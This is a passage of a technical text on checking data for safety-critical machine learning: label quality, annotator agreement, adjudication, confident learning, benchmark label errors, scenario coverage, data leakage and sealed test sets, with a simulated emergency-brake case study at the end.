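An annotator who knows the reason for the mark is more likely to correctly handle a case that the rule doesn't mention. The team should also try out the acceptance criterion before it orders 100,000 labels, in case annotators can't place hidden feet to within 10 centimetres.

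Peng and colleagues demonstrate DARS on an emergency braking system for cities. Their card classifies a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and a person riding one as a rider, because riders move faster. Wheelchair users count as riders but get an extra label, since they move more slowly than other riders.

The example also shows that a completed card can set a limit that its own checks cannot confirm. The annotation firm delivers 1,000 frames a week, the buyer audits 10 per cent, and more than 99 per cent of road users must be labelled. Suppose the 100 audited frames contain 300 road users, all labelled. By the 3/*n* rule, this is just enough to support the limit for road users as a whole, if misses are independent. But the card requires at least 10 per cent wheelchair users, so the audit might include only 30. For that group, an audit that finds no misses supports only a miss rate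 below 10 per cent, ten times the 1 per cent limit.

In the second part of their evaluation, Peng and colleagues looked for a part of DARS that could counter each of the 44 root causes in a list of 18 types of annotation error. The card addressed 29 causes and the rules 18, and every type of error had at least one cause covered. DARS could not address some causes, including annotator fatigue. The researchers did this matching themselves and simplified the braking case. Nobody has yet measured whether annotators who use DARS make fewer errors.

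### What an agreement score can show

A team can test an instruction by asking two annotators to label the same images independently. Suppose each marks 50 of 1,000 images as positive, with 25 images in common.

| | B: positive | B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: positive | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| A: negative | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They gave the same label to 950 images, so their raw agreement is 95 per cent. But most of this would happen by chance. Two people who each picked 50 images at random would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5 per cent of them on average. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 9.5 per cent the annotators achieved:

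$$\kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.47$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If positive images were common, and each annotator marked 500 images as positive and they agreed on 475 of them, raw agreement would again be 95 per cent but kappa would be 0.90. A fixed threshold such as "kappa above 0.6" is therefore harder to meet when the dangerous class is rare. The plan should require the whole table. In the example, the table shows the most worrying result, which is that B marked as negative half of the images that A marked as positive.

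A single agreement score can also fail to show where graders disagree. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three Polish specialists without special training in grading assessed 670 eyes. They agreed unanimously on 385, but 98 per cent of those were free of disease. They disagreed about severity for 34 of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild. The specialists' kappas of 0.52, 0.61 and 0.78 do not show how common disagreement was in these more serious cases.

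For ordered grades, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more. With quadratic weights, a three-step disagreement, such as none against severe, counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. This is reasonable if one-step differences are harmless, but here the step from mild to moderate can determine whether a patient sees a specialist.

Agreement scores cannot show that labels are correct. For example, railway annotators who all follow an instruction to mark orange lamps as yellow will agree perfectly, even if the instruction is wrong. An inspector checking the labels needs a better source than the annotators had, such as the signalling log, and should not have written or supervised the original labels.

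The team also needs to test its inspectors, which it can do by planting 100 wrong labels among the images and counting how many each inspector finds. An inspector who finds 80 of them misses about a fifth of errors, and the team should raise its upper bound on the error rate to account for this. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones. A distant red lamp labelled yellow is suitable, but a nearby red lamp labelled green is too easy to spot.

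### Majority vote or adjudication

When annotators disagree, a project needs a way to choose the final label. Krause and colleagues compared two methods, majority vote and adjudication. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 images independently, which gave the majority vote. For adjudication, they then discussed every image on which they differed until they all agreed.

The consensus grades identified 210 images with moderate or worse disease. The majority vote had missed 25 of these (11.9 per cent), grading 22 of them as free of disease. It had also produced 10 false positives relative to the consensus. The weighted kappa between the vote and the consensus was 0.91, which indicates strong overall agreement but doesn't measure how many cases the vote missed.

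Individually, the specialists missed between 18 and 26 per cent of the cases. If their misses were independent, a majority of three would miss about 13 per cent, so the result is roughly what one would expect from voting. A specialist who alone notices a microaneurysm is outvoted by the other two, but can point it out to them in a discussion. The discussions also revealed that dust spots on the lens looked like disease in many images, and led to more precise boundaries between the grades.

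AMLAS cites this study as finding that the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors after a switch from majority labels to adjudicated ones. I can't find support for that figure in the paper's text or tables. For moderate or worse disease, the final model had an AUC of 0.986 against both kinds of label, and two earlier versions scored slightly lower against the adjudicated ones. Krause and colleagues used adjudicated labels only for the validation and test sets, and left the effect on training for future work.

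The paper does support the value of good labels in the validation set. The team adjudicated only 3,737 images for that set, while about 1.67 million training images kept their ordinary grades. It then tested different image resolutions for detecting mild or worse disease. Higher resolution improved the AUC by only about 1 per cent when measured against majority labels, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against adjudicated labels. With the weaker labels, the developers might have decided against the higher resolution. A team with few experts should therefore use them on the validation and test sets first.

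Panels can adjudicate labels remotely. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* reports agreement (kappa) of 0.92 to 0.96 between panels using an online tool and the baseline procedure. Panels that also had a checklist of features reached consensus in fewer rounds.

But adjudication doesn't catch errors that all the graders make. The specialists discussed only images on which they disagreed, so a case that all three missed stayed in the dataset as healthy. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a senior ophthalmologist settled disagreements between two optometrists, so a case that both missed would also have gone uncorrected. To look for such errors, the team can have a new expert grade a random sample of the unanimous images.

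Another shortcut is to discard the difficult images. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three consultants voted on each eye, and the researchers discarded any eye on which all three differed. This probably removed some of the hardest cases from the test, so the score may overstate how well the tool would perform in a clinic that has to treat every patient.

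### Finding wrong labels with a model

Experts can't discuss a million images, but a program can select suspicious labels for them. The best-known method is confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang developed. In outline, it works like this:

1. Divide the dataset into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and let it predict the labels of the fifth. Repeat this until every sample has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
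2. For each class *j*, calculate a threshold *t*ⱼ, the average probability that the model gives to class *j* on the samples labelled *j*.
3. For each sample, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable.
4. If this class differs from the label, treat the label as suspect.

In symbols, if *X*ⱼ is the set of samples labelled *j*, the threshold is

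$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j}\hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0.90 for red and 0.70 for yellow, because the model is generally less confident about yellow signals. An image labelled yellow is suspect if the model gives it a 0.93 probability of being red. An image labelled red is suspect if the model gives it a 0.75 probability of being yellow, but not if that probability is 0.60. A fixed threshold of 0.90 for both classes would miss the image with the 0.75 probability. The method also counts how often each label occurs with each suspected class and uses the counts to estimate which classes annotators confuse.

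All frames from one approach to a signal must go into the same part of the data split. Otherwise the model can learn a wrong label from one frame and repeat it on the next, so the wrong label looks correct.

The method cannot find consistent errors, such as the distant red lamps that all the annotators marked as yellow, because each of the five models learns them too. If one careful annotator had labelled five of those lamps red, the method might flag those five labels, and a team that corrected flagged labels automatically would replace its only correct labels for these lamps with wrong ones. People therefore need to review the flagged labels and inspect a random sample of the rest.

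### Errors in well-known test sets

In 2021, Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller applied confident learning to the test sets of ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Human reviewers confirmed about half of the suspect labels as errors. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average across the ten datasets, and at least 6 per cent in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The true rates could be higher because the reviewers checked only labels that the method had flagged.

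Label errors matter most when models are nearly perfect. In 2025, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues released GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems for language models. They reviewed 219 problems on which models had disagreed with the recorded answer or made errors, removed 110 as flawed or ambiguous, and corrected the answers to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B each had 45 errors on the original test, but on the corrected one Claude had 2 and Llama had 17. The two models had looked equally reliable because most of the errors counted against them were faults in the test.

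A label can also be a program, such as the automatic tests that decide whether a language model has correctly repaired each of the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of these tasks, in which at least 82 (59.4 per cent) had serious flaws in the tests or the task description. Some tests rejected correct repairs for lacking details that the task never mentioned. OpenAI had selected tasks that its model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the 82 flawed tasks alone are 16 per cent of the 500. Software developers had reviewed all of these tasks in 2024, before the benchmark's release.

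Both audits started from cases where a model's output differed from the label. This is an efficient way to find labels that penalise good models but, like confident learning, it misses wrong labels that the models reproduce.

### Accurate labels for the wrong quantity

A dataset can be unfit even when every label is accurate. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it had learned to predict health costs, which are easy to obtain from insurance records.

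Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than their health justified. At the score where the programme enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

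None of the checks described so far would have found this. The costs were correct, and two clerks would have copied the same figures. Confident learning flags labels that do not fit the pattern in the data, but here the bias was part of that pattern. The researchers found it because they had a second measure of health, the number of active chronic conditions, and compared it with the score separately for each group. When they worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

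*Lessons Learned from Developing ML for Healthcare* (Liu and Chen, 2019) recommends the same kind of comparison for medical images, such as using a biopsy to confirm what a radiologist saw. The second measurement can be too expensive for the whole dataset, but a sample from each important slice may be enough. For macular oedema, a team could take depth scans of a few hundred patients and count how many with oedema had no fatty deposits. It helps to first write down what the system needs beside what the label records. For the pneumonia images from Mount Sinai, these would be "the patient has pneumonia" and "the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility".

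### When annotators have good reason to disagree

Some researchers object to seeking a single label at all. They argue that disagreement among competent people is information about the image, which a vote or a consensus destroys. One of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees thought unambiguous annotation requirements were impossible to write because images themselves are ambiguous. The retina specialists also found images that the official definitions did not clearly place in either the moderate or the severe grade, and a consensus on such an image may only reflect which specialist argued best.

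I think the objection is right about some disagreements but wrong about most of those in the retinal study. The majority vote of a second group, three ophthalmologists, differed from the consensus 193 times. The most common reason, accounting for 36 per cent of these differences, was a missed microaneurysm, which is an oversight rather than a difference of opinion.

A team can find out why annotators disagree by trying to resolve the disagreement. It first clarifies the instruction and has them label the images again, then gives them a better view, such as the full resolution or the preceding frames. If they still disagree, the team should keep every individual label instead of only the most common one. It can then train the model on the proportion of annotators who chose each label, or train it to predict each annotator's answer separately.

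How to interpret these proportions depends on the task. If three annotators call a lamp yellow and two call it red, the lamp still had only one colour, which the signalling log records. The split shows that the image is hard to read, so the team should take the label from the log and record the split in the metadata. The team can then score the model separately on disputed images and check whether its confidence is suitably low on them. No such log exists for a severity grade, so the clinic has to decide how to use a split. It might refer every patient whom at least one specialist graded as moderate, which it can't do if the dataset contains only the majority's "mild". People comparing answers from a language model may disagree even with full information, because they can want different things from an answer.

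## Checking scenario coverage and the independence of test data

Correct labels do not make up for conditions missing from a dataset. To find these gaps, engineers divide the operating domain into combinations of conditions and count the samples in each. They also have to decide how many test samples each condition needs and make sure the training data does not contain those samples or very similar ones.

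### Counting combinations

AMLAS illustrates the count with a system that recognises 43 road signs. Hawkins and colleagues divide three conditions into levels:

| Condition | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Early morning, mid morning, noon, late afternoon, evening, late evening, night | 7 |
| Weather | Clear, light rain, heavy rain, light fog, heavy fog, light snow, heavy snow | 7 |
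| Share of the sign that is hidden | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent | 8 |

With 43 signs, this gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, or cells. A program can list all of them, count the images whose metadata match each one, and report the cells with none. In the AMLAS example, it finds no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. The program should also look for larger gaps. If no image shows heavy snow, one line reporting that gap is more useful than 2,408 lines about separate empty cells.

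Ordinary driving is a slow way to collect images of rare combinations of conditions. Suppose heavy snow falls in 0.5 per cent of images, 10 per cent of images come from the early morning, 2 per cent of signs are 60 per cent hidden, and 1 per cent of signs are of a particular type. If these features are independent, all four occur together in one image in ten million. The team therefore has to search for such images. Abbaspour and colleagues treat this as a problem of planning drives that cover as many of the required conditions together as possible over the shortest distance.

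The count is useful only if the levels are well chosen. When a team divides a continuous quantity into bins, AMLAS calls for an argument that supports the choice of bins. One reasonable criterion is that the model should perform about equally well at both ends of a bin, which the team can test with a pilot model. If the pilot model reads 99 per cent of signs that are 61 per cent hidden but only 80 per cent of those that are 69 per cent hidden, a bin from 60 to 70 per cent is too wide, because easy images alone could fill it.

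Two of the scales in the example would need to be revised in a real project. "Evening" is light in June and dark in December, so the sun's elevation or the measured brightness would be a better scale. The weather scale allows only one entry per image, although rain and fog can occur together. Separate three-level scales for rain, fog and snow would give 27 weather combinations and 65,016 cells, some of them impossible.

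### Pairs of conditions

Because the number of cells multiplies with every new feature, software testers often settle for pairwise coverage. They require every two levels of different features to occur together in at least one sample. For the road signs, the number of pairs is

$$43\cdot7 + 43\cdot7 + 43\cdot8 + 7\cdot7 + 7\cdot8 + 7\cdot8 = 1{,}107$$

Each image has four features, so it covers six pairs of feature values. At least 344 images are needed because each of the 43 signs must appear at each of the eight levels of hiding, and 344 well-chosen images are enough to cover all 1,107 pairs.

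Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Suppose the model misreads the 40 mph sign only when the sign is 70 per cent hidden in heavy snow. A dataset can include that sign 70 per cent hidden in clear weather, the same sign fully visible in heavy snow, and a different sign 70 per cent hidden in heavy snow. It then contains all three pairs but not the combination that causes the failure. A set of 344 images can show at most one in seven of the 2,408 combinations of sign, weather and hiding. A low sun, a wet road and the camera's direction, for example, interact to cause glare. Where the hazard analysis suggests that three conditions interact in this way, the team should require images that combine all three.

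Any coverage figure also depends on the list of features. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measured pairwise coverage for a network that marks railway tracks in images from trains and trams. The dataset contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, which looks nearly perfect. But its weather labels were only sunny, rainy and cloudy. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the network's score fell from 57.68 to 43.87 per cent. (The score, mean intersection over union, divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the area that either of them covers.)

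They found the missing fog with a method for searching out critical scenarios, which has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as pairwise coverage, and identify the kind of fault it can reveal.
2. Apply it to the test set, and add samples if the result is below the target.
3. Run the model on the new samples. If it does worse on them than on the old ones, they have exposed a weakness and are worth keeping.
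4. Repeat with another measure that can reveal other faults.

In a second case, a model missed 3.33 per cent of stop signs in the original test images. The conditions covered did not include snow, and the model missed 32.6 per cent when artificial snow was added. A runtime monitor, which rejects images unlike those the model was trained on, reduced the miss rate to 7.9 per cent among the snowy images it accepted. The share of images rejected also matters, because a monitor could achieve a low miss rate by rejecting nearly everything.

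The third step is weaker when the new samples are artificial. In one experiment, the researchers altered images to produce combinations of neuron activity that the test set lacked, and the model missed 98.33 per cent of the signs. This result is a concern only if a camera could take such pictures. Sahu and Carlan ask engineers to check whether artificial attacks on a model could occur in the operating domain, and the same check makes sense for these images. For example, a team could compare results on artificial fog with results on a few hundred real foggy images.

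### Gaps that remain

Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical datasets will be incomplete, but want the team to list the gaps and explain why each is not a problem for safety. They mention JAAD, a public dataset of pedestrians with detailed labels and a wide range of poses but few types of crossing. A team that uses it may have to explain why those crossings suit the planned deployment.

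A good explanation for a missing combination is one that a reviewer can check. The combination may be physically impossible, or the system may switch itself off in that condition, which someone can test. The team can also point to results in neighbouring cells. For the missing 40 mph sign, it could show that the model reads the same sign reliably in light rain when 40 or 60 per cent of it is hidden, and when 50 per cent is hidden later in the morning. This argument is much weaker for a sign that is 70 per cent hidden in heavy snow at night, because that cell is at the edge of the table, with no harder case next to it.

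Rarity alone is a poor reason to leave a condition out of the test data. A condition that occurs on one journey in 10,000 will occur about once a day in a fleet that makes 10,000 journeys a day.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) names the completeness and representativeness of data among the main challenges for machine learning in aviation. Its two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), looked for ways to assess both. According to Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues' *MLEAP Final report* (2024), the project identified more than fifteen factors that influence them, reviewed over 80 references, and tried out the most promising methods, first on small datasets and then on aviation tasks such as collision avoidance and detecting aircraft damage.

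None of the methods could isolate even some of the factors. Their results were "fuzzy" and needed careful expert analysis, and the experiments on speech data gave no helpful results. Galibert and colleagues dismissed few of the methods and still consider them useful for organising an assessment. They recommend starting from the operating domain, which determines what to collect, and then using the trained model's behaviour to adjust the dataset. A verification plan should therefore list conditions and minimum counts instead of relying on a single completeness score from a tool.

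### Rare hazards and operational proportions

A dataset is complete if every required condition is present, and representative if the conditions occur in the same proportions as in operation. A dataset with one image in each of the 16,856 cells is complete but not representative, because heavy snow is as common in it as clear weather. A random sample of journeys is representative, but it will almost certainly leave many cells empty.

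Because a proportional test set contains so few images of rare hazards, a team can test difficult cases separately. It can also put extra dangerous images into one set and correct the proportions afterwards. If *w*ᵢ is the share of condition *i* in operation and *p̂*ᵢ is the error rate on the test images of that condition, the estimated error rate in operation is

$$\hat p = \sum_i w_i\,\hat p_i$$

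For example, the railway company's trains face a low sun behind the signal on 4 per cent of approaches, but the company chooses low-sun images for half of its 10,000-image test set. The model makes 25 errors on the 5,000 ordinary images and 1,500 on the 5,000 low-sun images, a raw error rate of 15.25 per cent. Weighting the two groups by how often they occur gives 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 30 = 1.68 per cent, which is the error rate in service.

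The extra images make the low-sun result much more precise. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the estimate, is 0.65 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the 400 low-sun images in a proportional set. In this case, even the estimate of the overall rate improves slightly, as its standard error falls from 0.11 to 0.10 points.

The correction depends on the weights. If the sun is actually low on 8 per cent of approaches, the error rate in service is 2.86 per cent. The company therefore needs a separate source for the weights, such as its timetable and the calculated position of the sun. The images of each condition also have to be a random sample of that condition. If staff choose the most dazzling low-sun images, the 30 per cent error rate is too high and no weight can correct it. Weighting also cannot make up for a condition with no test images, because there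 is no error rate to put into the formula.

### How many test images are enough

The 3/*n* rule for inspecting labels also applies to a model's failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model fails in less than 0.1 per cent of cases in one condition, a team needs about 3,000 independent test samples without a failure. If the condition makes up 0.5 per cent of randomly collected data, the team has to collect about 3,000 / 0.005 = 600,000 images to get that many samples, but only about 3,000 if it films that condition specifically.

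As with labels, a plan that allows for one failure needs more data, here about 4,700 samples or nearly 950,000 random images. A model that only just meets the limit will usually fail the test. To have about a four-in-five chance of getting through 3,000 samples without a failure, a model needs a true failure rate of roughly 0.008 per cent, a thirteenth of the permitted rate.

No team can test every cell with 3,000 images. The road-sign example has 392 combinations of time, weather and occlusion, which would require about 1.2 million images, or over 50 million if the team tested each type of sign separately. A team therefore has to reserve strict limits for conditions that the hazard analysis identifies as dangerous, and test the others in larger groups. Putting one image in a cell shows very little because, by the same calculation, one correct answer only supports the conclusion that the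 failure rate is below 95 per cent.

The samples also have to be independent, and successive video frames are not. If the model misreads a signal in one frame, it will probably misread it in the next. Suppose that a test set of *n* = 3,000 frames comes from 60 approaches, with *m* = 50 frames from each, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors on frames from the same approach. A common approximation for the effective number of samples is

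$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If *ρ* is 0.8, the 3,000 frames give about as much information as 75 independent ones, and a test with no errors supports an upper limit on the error rate of about 4 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If the model makes no errors, the team can't estimate *ρ* from the results. It is then safer to count each approach as one sample, and as a failure if the model makes a dangerous error on it.

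When there are enough errors, a team can estimate the uncertainty by resampling. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026), a study of driving models, draws whole drives at random from its test data, allowing repeats, and calculates the score each time. It does this 2,000 times, and the spread of the scores gives the uncertainty. Drawing single scenes instead would understate the uncertainty. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental imaging, warns of the same mistake when the data include several X-rays from one patient.

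### Why theory cannot replace the test set

Learning theory offers bounds on a model's error that need only the training data. A simple one shows why they are of little use for large networks. If training selects one of *N* possible models using *n* independent samples, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true error rate exceeds the error rate on those samples by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

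A network with one million parameters of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln *N* is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, the bound is about 10.5, or 1,050 percentage points, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. The team would need about 111 billion images to reduce the bound to one percentage point. The bound is loose because it must hold for every setting of the parameters, including settings that training would never reach.

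Researchers have developed finer bounds, some of which depend on the size of the network's parameters. Galibert and colleagues reviewed such methods for EASA and listed misunderstanding them as a pitfall of development. Some of these norm-based measures tend to give better scores to networks that do worse on new data.

A hidden test set avoids the problem because the model is fixed before testing, so *N* is 1. With 100,000 independent test images and *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives 0.39 percentage points. This works only if the test data had no influence on the model.

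### Test data from familiar places

A standard test set can lack independence without anyone noticing, as happened in online mapping for automated driving. An online mapping model draws the lanes, road edges and crossings around a car from its current sensor data, so that the car can drive where it has no stored map. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) examined two datasets commonly used to train and test such models. The makers of nuScenes recorded about 1,000 drives in Boston and Singapore and divided them by time, so no drive appeared in two sets. But the cars had driven the same streets repeatedly, and 85.5 per cent of the test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. In the other dataset, Argoverse 2, the figure was 41.9 per cent.

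A model could therefore score well by recognising a street and recalling its map. When Lilja and colleagues divided the data by place, the score of the best camera-based model fell from 72.7 to 26.2 points out of 100 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. With the original split, one model had drawn road edges that no camera could see.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on four times as many frames from the nuScenes drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points with the original split but by at most 0.7 with the split by place, so the extra frames mainly helped the model on streets already in its training data.

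The new split changed both the training and the test data, so part of the fall in the scores could have another cause. Poh and colleagues controlled for this on NAVSIM, a benchmark for models that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. In the original split, 89.6 per cent of test scenes lay within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model once on the original split and once on a split by place, then tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had seen in training. The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when they had not trained on the places in the test scenes. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points, so other differences between the training sets explain only part of the loss.

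The loss was concentrated in the places where memorisation would cause it. One model lost 6.9 points at places that a training drive in the original split had passed in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The share of scenes in which it failed completely rose from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent.

An earlier study by Löwens and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after removing Pittsburgh from one model's training data. The model's score did not drop on a benchmark that includes computer-generated views away from the recorded path. Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh, but tested two other models on recorded scenes. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in other cities. Since the models and scenes differed, memory may matter less with generated views, which Poh and colleagues did not test.

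Researchers have begun to separate training and test data by location. *MapLightning* (2026) uses the split by Lilja and colleagues as its default for mapping, but keeps the original nuScenes split for object detection, because overlap matters less for cars and pedestrians, which move. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents the new KITScenes dataset, which keeps test scenes at least 50 metres from the others and training scenes at least 40 metres from validation scenes. A minimum of 5 metres would be too small, because if a model maps an area 60 metres long, even two samples 10 metres apart on a straight road share five-sixths of it.

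### Leakage across the sciences

Leakage occurs when information passes between training and test data and makes the results look better than they should. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found 22 reviews of such errors, covering 294 affected papers in 17 fields. A later count, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These are minimum counts and do not give the share of all papers with leakage, because the researchers looked for reviews that reported errors and did not draw a random sample of papers.

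Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The team reports the score on the training data |
| Joint processing | The team fills in missing values using the whole dataset |
| Joint selection of features | The team keeps the measurements that best predict the answer in all the data, including the test data |
| Duplicates | The same image is in both sets |
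| Illegitimate features | A model "predicts" high blood pressure from the patient's blood pressure drugs |
| Leakage from the future | The training data are later than the test data |
| Dependent samples | Images of one patient are in both sets |
| Biased test sample | The team leaves out borderline cases |

They then re-examined papers on predicting civil wars in which complex models had seemed to beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantively better.

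Dependent samples are a particular problem in medicine, where one patient often supplies many samples. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, studied models that detect schizophrenia from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Researchers cut each recording into segments of a few seconds. If they split the segments at random between training and test sets, the same person can appear in both, and a model can learn to recognise the person rather than the illness. Of 119 published evaluations, 74 had some form of leakage, 25 had none, and 20 were described too incompletely to tell. The median best accuracy was 97 per cent with leakage and 86 per cent without.

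Racz and Csukly also ran the comparison themselves on three datasets. On recordings of 14 patients and 14 healthy people, where guessing would be right half the time, one method was 97.5 per cent accurate when segments were split at random between training and test data, and 64.7 per cent accurate when no person's segments appeared in both. A modern model pretrained on large amounts of other brain recordings dropped from 98.3 to 73.1 per cent, so pretraining did not prevent the problem. The drop varied across the nine comparisons, and in one it was only 4 points and could have been due to chance.

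*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* reports a similar experiment with brain scans, in which accuracy was 94 per cent when slices of one scan could be in both sets and 66 per cent when they could not. Researchers often have the information for a proper split but don't use it. According to *MalariaNet*, a well-known malaria dataset has 27,558 images of blood cells from about 200 patients' slides. Every filename includes the slide's identifier, yet researchers usually split the cells at random.

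*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examines 128 datasets in a standard archive for classification of time series, such as sensor readings. In 41 of them, the test set was not independent of the training set, and 65 lacked the information needed to tell whether the training and test data came from separate sources.

### Choosing what to keep together

How a team should split its data into training and test sets depends on what it wants to claim. Kapoor and Narayanan do not count dependence between the two sets as leakage if the same dependence will exist in use. A train that runs on one line passes the same signals every day, so it is fair to test it at familiar signals on new days. But this test gives no evidence about a new line, or about a familiar place where someone has moved the signal.

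| Claim | What must stay in one set |
|---|---|
| The model works on new journeys along known lines | All frames from one journey |
| It works on new lines | All images from one area |
| It works for new patients | All images and recordings of one patient |
| It works at new hospitals | All data from one hospital |
| It will work next year | All data from one period, with the test period last |

If several independence claims apply, they can link samples into chains. For example, if one journey passes signals A and B and another passes B and C, a rule that keeps each journey and each place in a single set soon puts the whole railway into one set. The team then has to cut journeys at the boundaries between areas. Poh and colleagues did this with nuScenes, dividing drives that crossed a boundary and discarding pieces shorter than two frames. Some dependence will remain near the boundary, so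 the plan should specify a minimum distance between samples in different sets and how many samples may be closer than that.

The team has to split the data into training and test sets before any processing that learns from it. If the team fills in missing blood pressures with a line fitted to all patients, the test patients influence the training data. When Racz and Csukly selected features on the whole dataset before dividing it by person, accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points. Altered copies, such as rotated X-rays, belong in the same set as the original.

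Afterwards, a program can look for identical files, near-identical images and group identifiers that occur in more than one set. The team can also train the model twice, once with a random split and once with the chosen groups kept together. If the random split gives a much higher score, as in the brain recordings, the model is probably using something that samples in the same group share.

### Hiding and replacing the test set

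Even a perfectly separated test set loses its independence when developers respond to its results. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls this "test-set erosion". Test feedback can influence which features, models and decision thresholds developers choose, when they stop training, and which results they report.

Choosing the model version with the best test score can make the error rate look much lower than it is, even if nobody looks at the test images. Suppose developers build 100 versions of a model, each with a true error rate of 1 per cent, and test them all on the same 10,000 images. If the versions make their errors independently, the best one will show an error rate of about 0.75 per cent by luck alone. Real versions tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the effect.

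AMLAS requires the test data to stay hidden from the developers, so someone outside the development team should store the data, run the model and record each use, including the version tested and what the developers learned. Before the test, the team freezes the model and sets the thresholds and the pass criterion. The developers learn little from a pass alone, but if they receive a list of failed images and change the model in response, they need a new test set for the next version.

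The old images remain useful as training or validation data. New test images must come from new journeys, places or patients, depending on the claim, because more frames from the old sources would bring back the same dependence. For a limit of 0.1 per cent in low sun, each replacement test set requires another 3,000 approaches. A company that expects several rounds of changes should budget for several test sets from the start and keep the unused ones sealed.

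## Testing whether the data requirements produce the required behaviour

A team can trace every data requirement to a hazard, check every label and seal its test set, and still train a model that behaves unsafely. Hawkins and colleagues accept that good data make a safe model possible but don't guarantee one. In one of their examples, a model scores lower than expected and fails more often on images with bright sunlight. The team might collect more such images, but it first needs to find the cause, because more images won't fix every failure of this kind.

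Few projects publish enough detail for an outsider to trace a data requirement through to the system's behaviour. One exception is SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians, which Borg, Henriksson and colleagues describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They released its requirements, code and test results, along with 185 gigabytes of data.

### An emergency brake in a simulator

SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator. Its radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network called the detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, which Borg and colleagues call the safety cage, compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects the detection if the two look too different. SMIRK brakes only if the safety cage accepts the detection.

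The operating domain is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road, on a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright.

The team identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, although the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes when no pedestrian is present, which the team calls ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The performance requirements therefore limit both missed pedestrians and false detections.

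The team derived 20 data requirements from these, grouped under the four AMLAS properties. Scripts then generated the images. Each of eight human figures went through the same 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928 scenarios. The figure crosses the road in 560 of the 616 and walks along the road in the other 56. The scenarios vary the figure's speed, direction and position, while the car stands still and its camera takes ten images a second. Another 100 scenarios show simple shapes, such as cones, that should not trigger the brake.

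The team split the data by figure, so that each test would use people the detector had never seen:

| Set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development (training and validation) | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

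### Requirements that passed too easily

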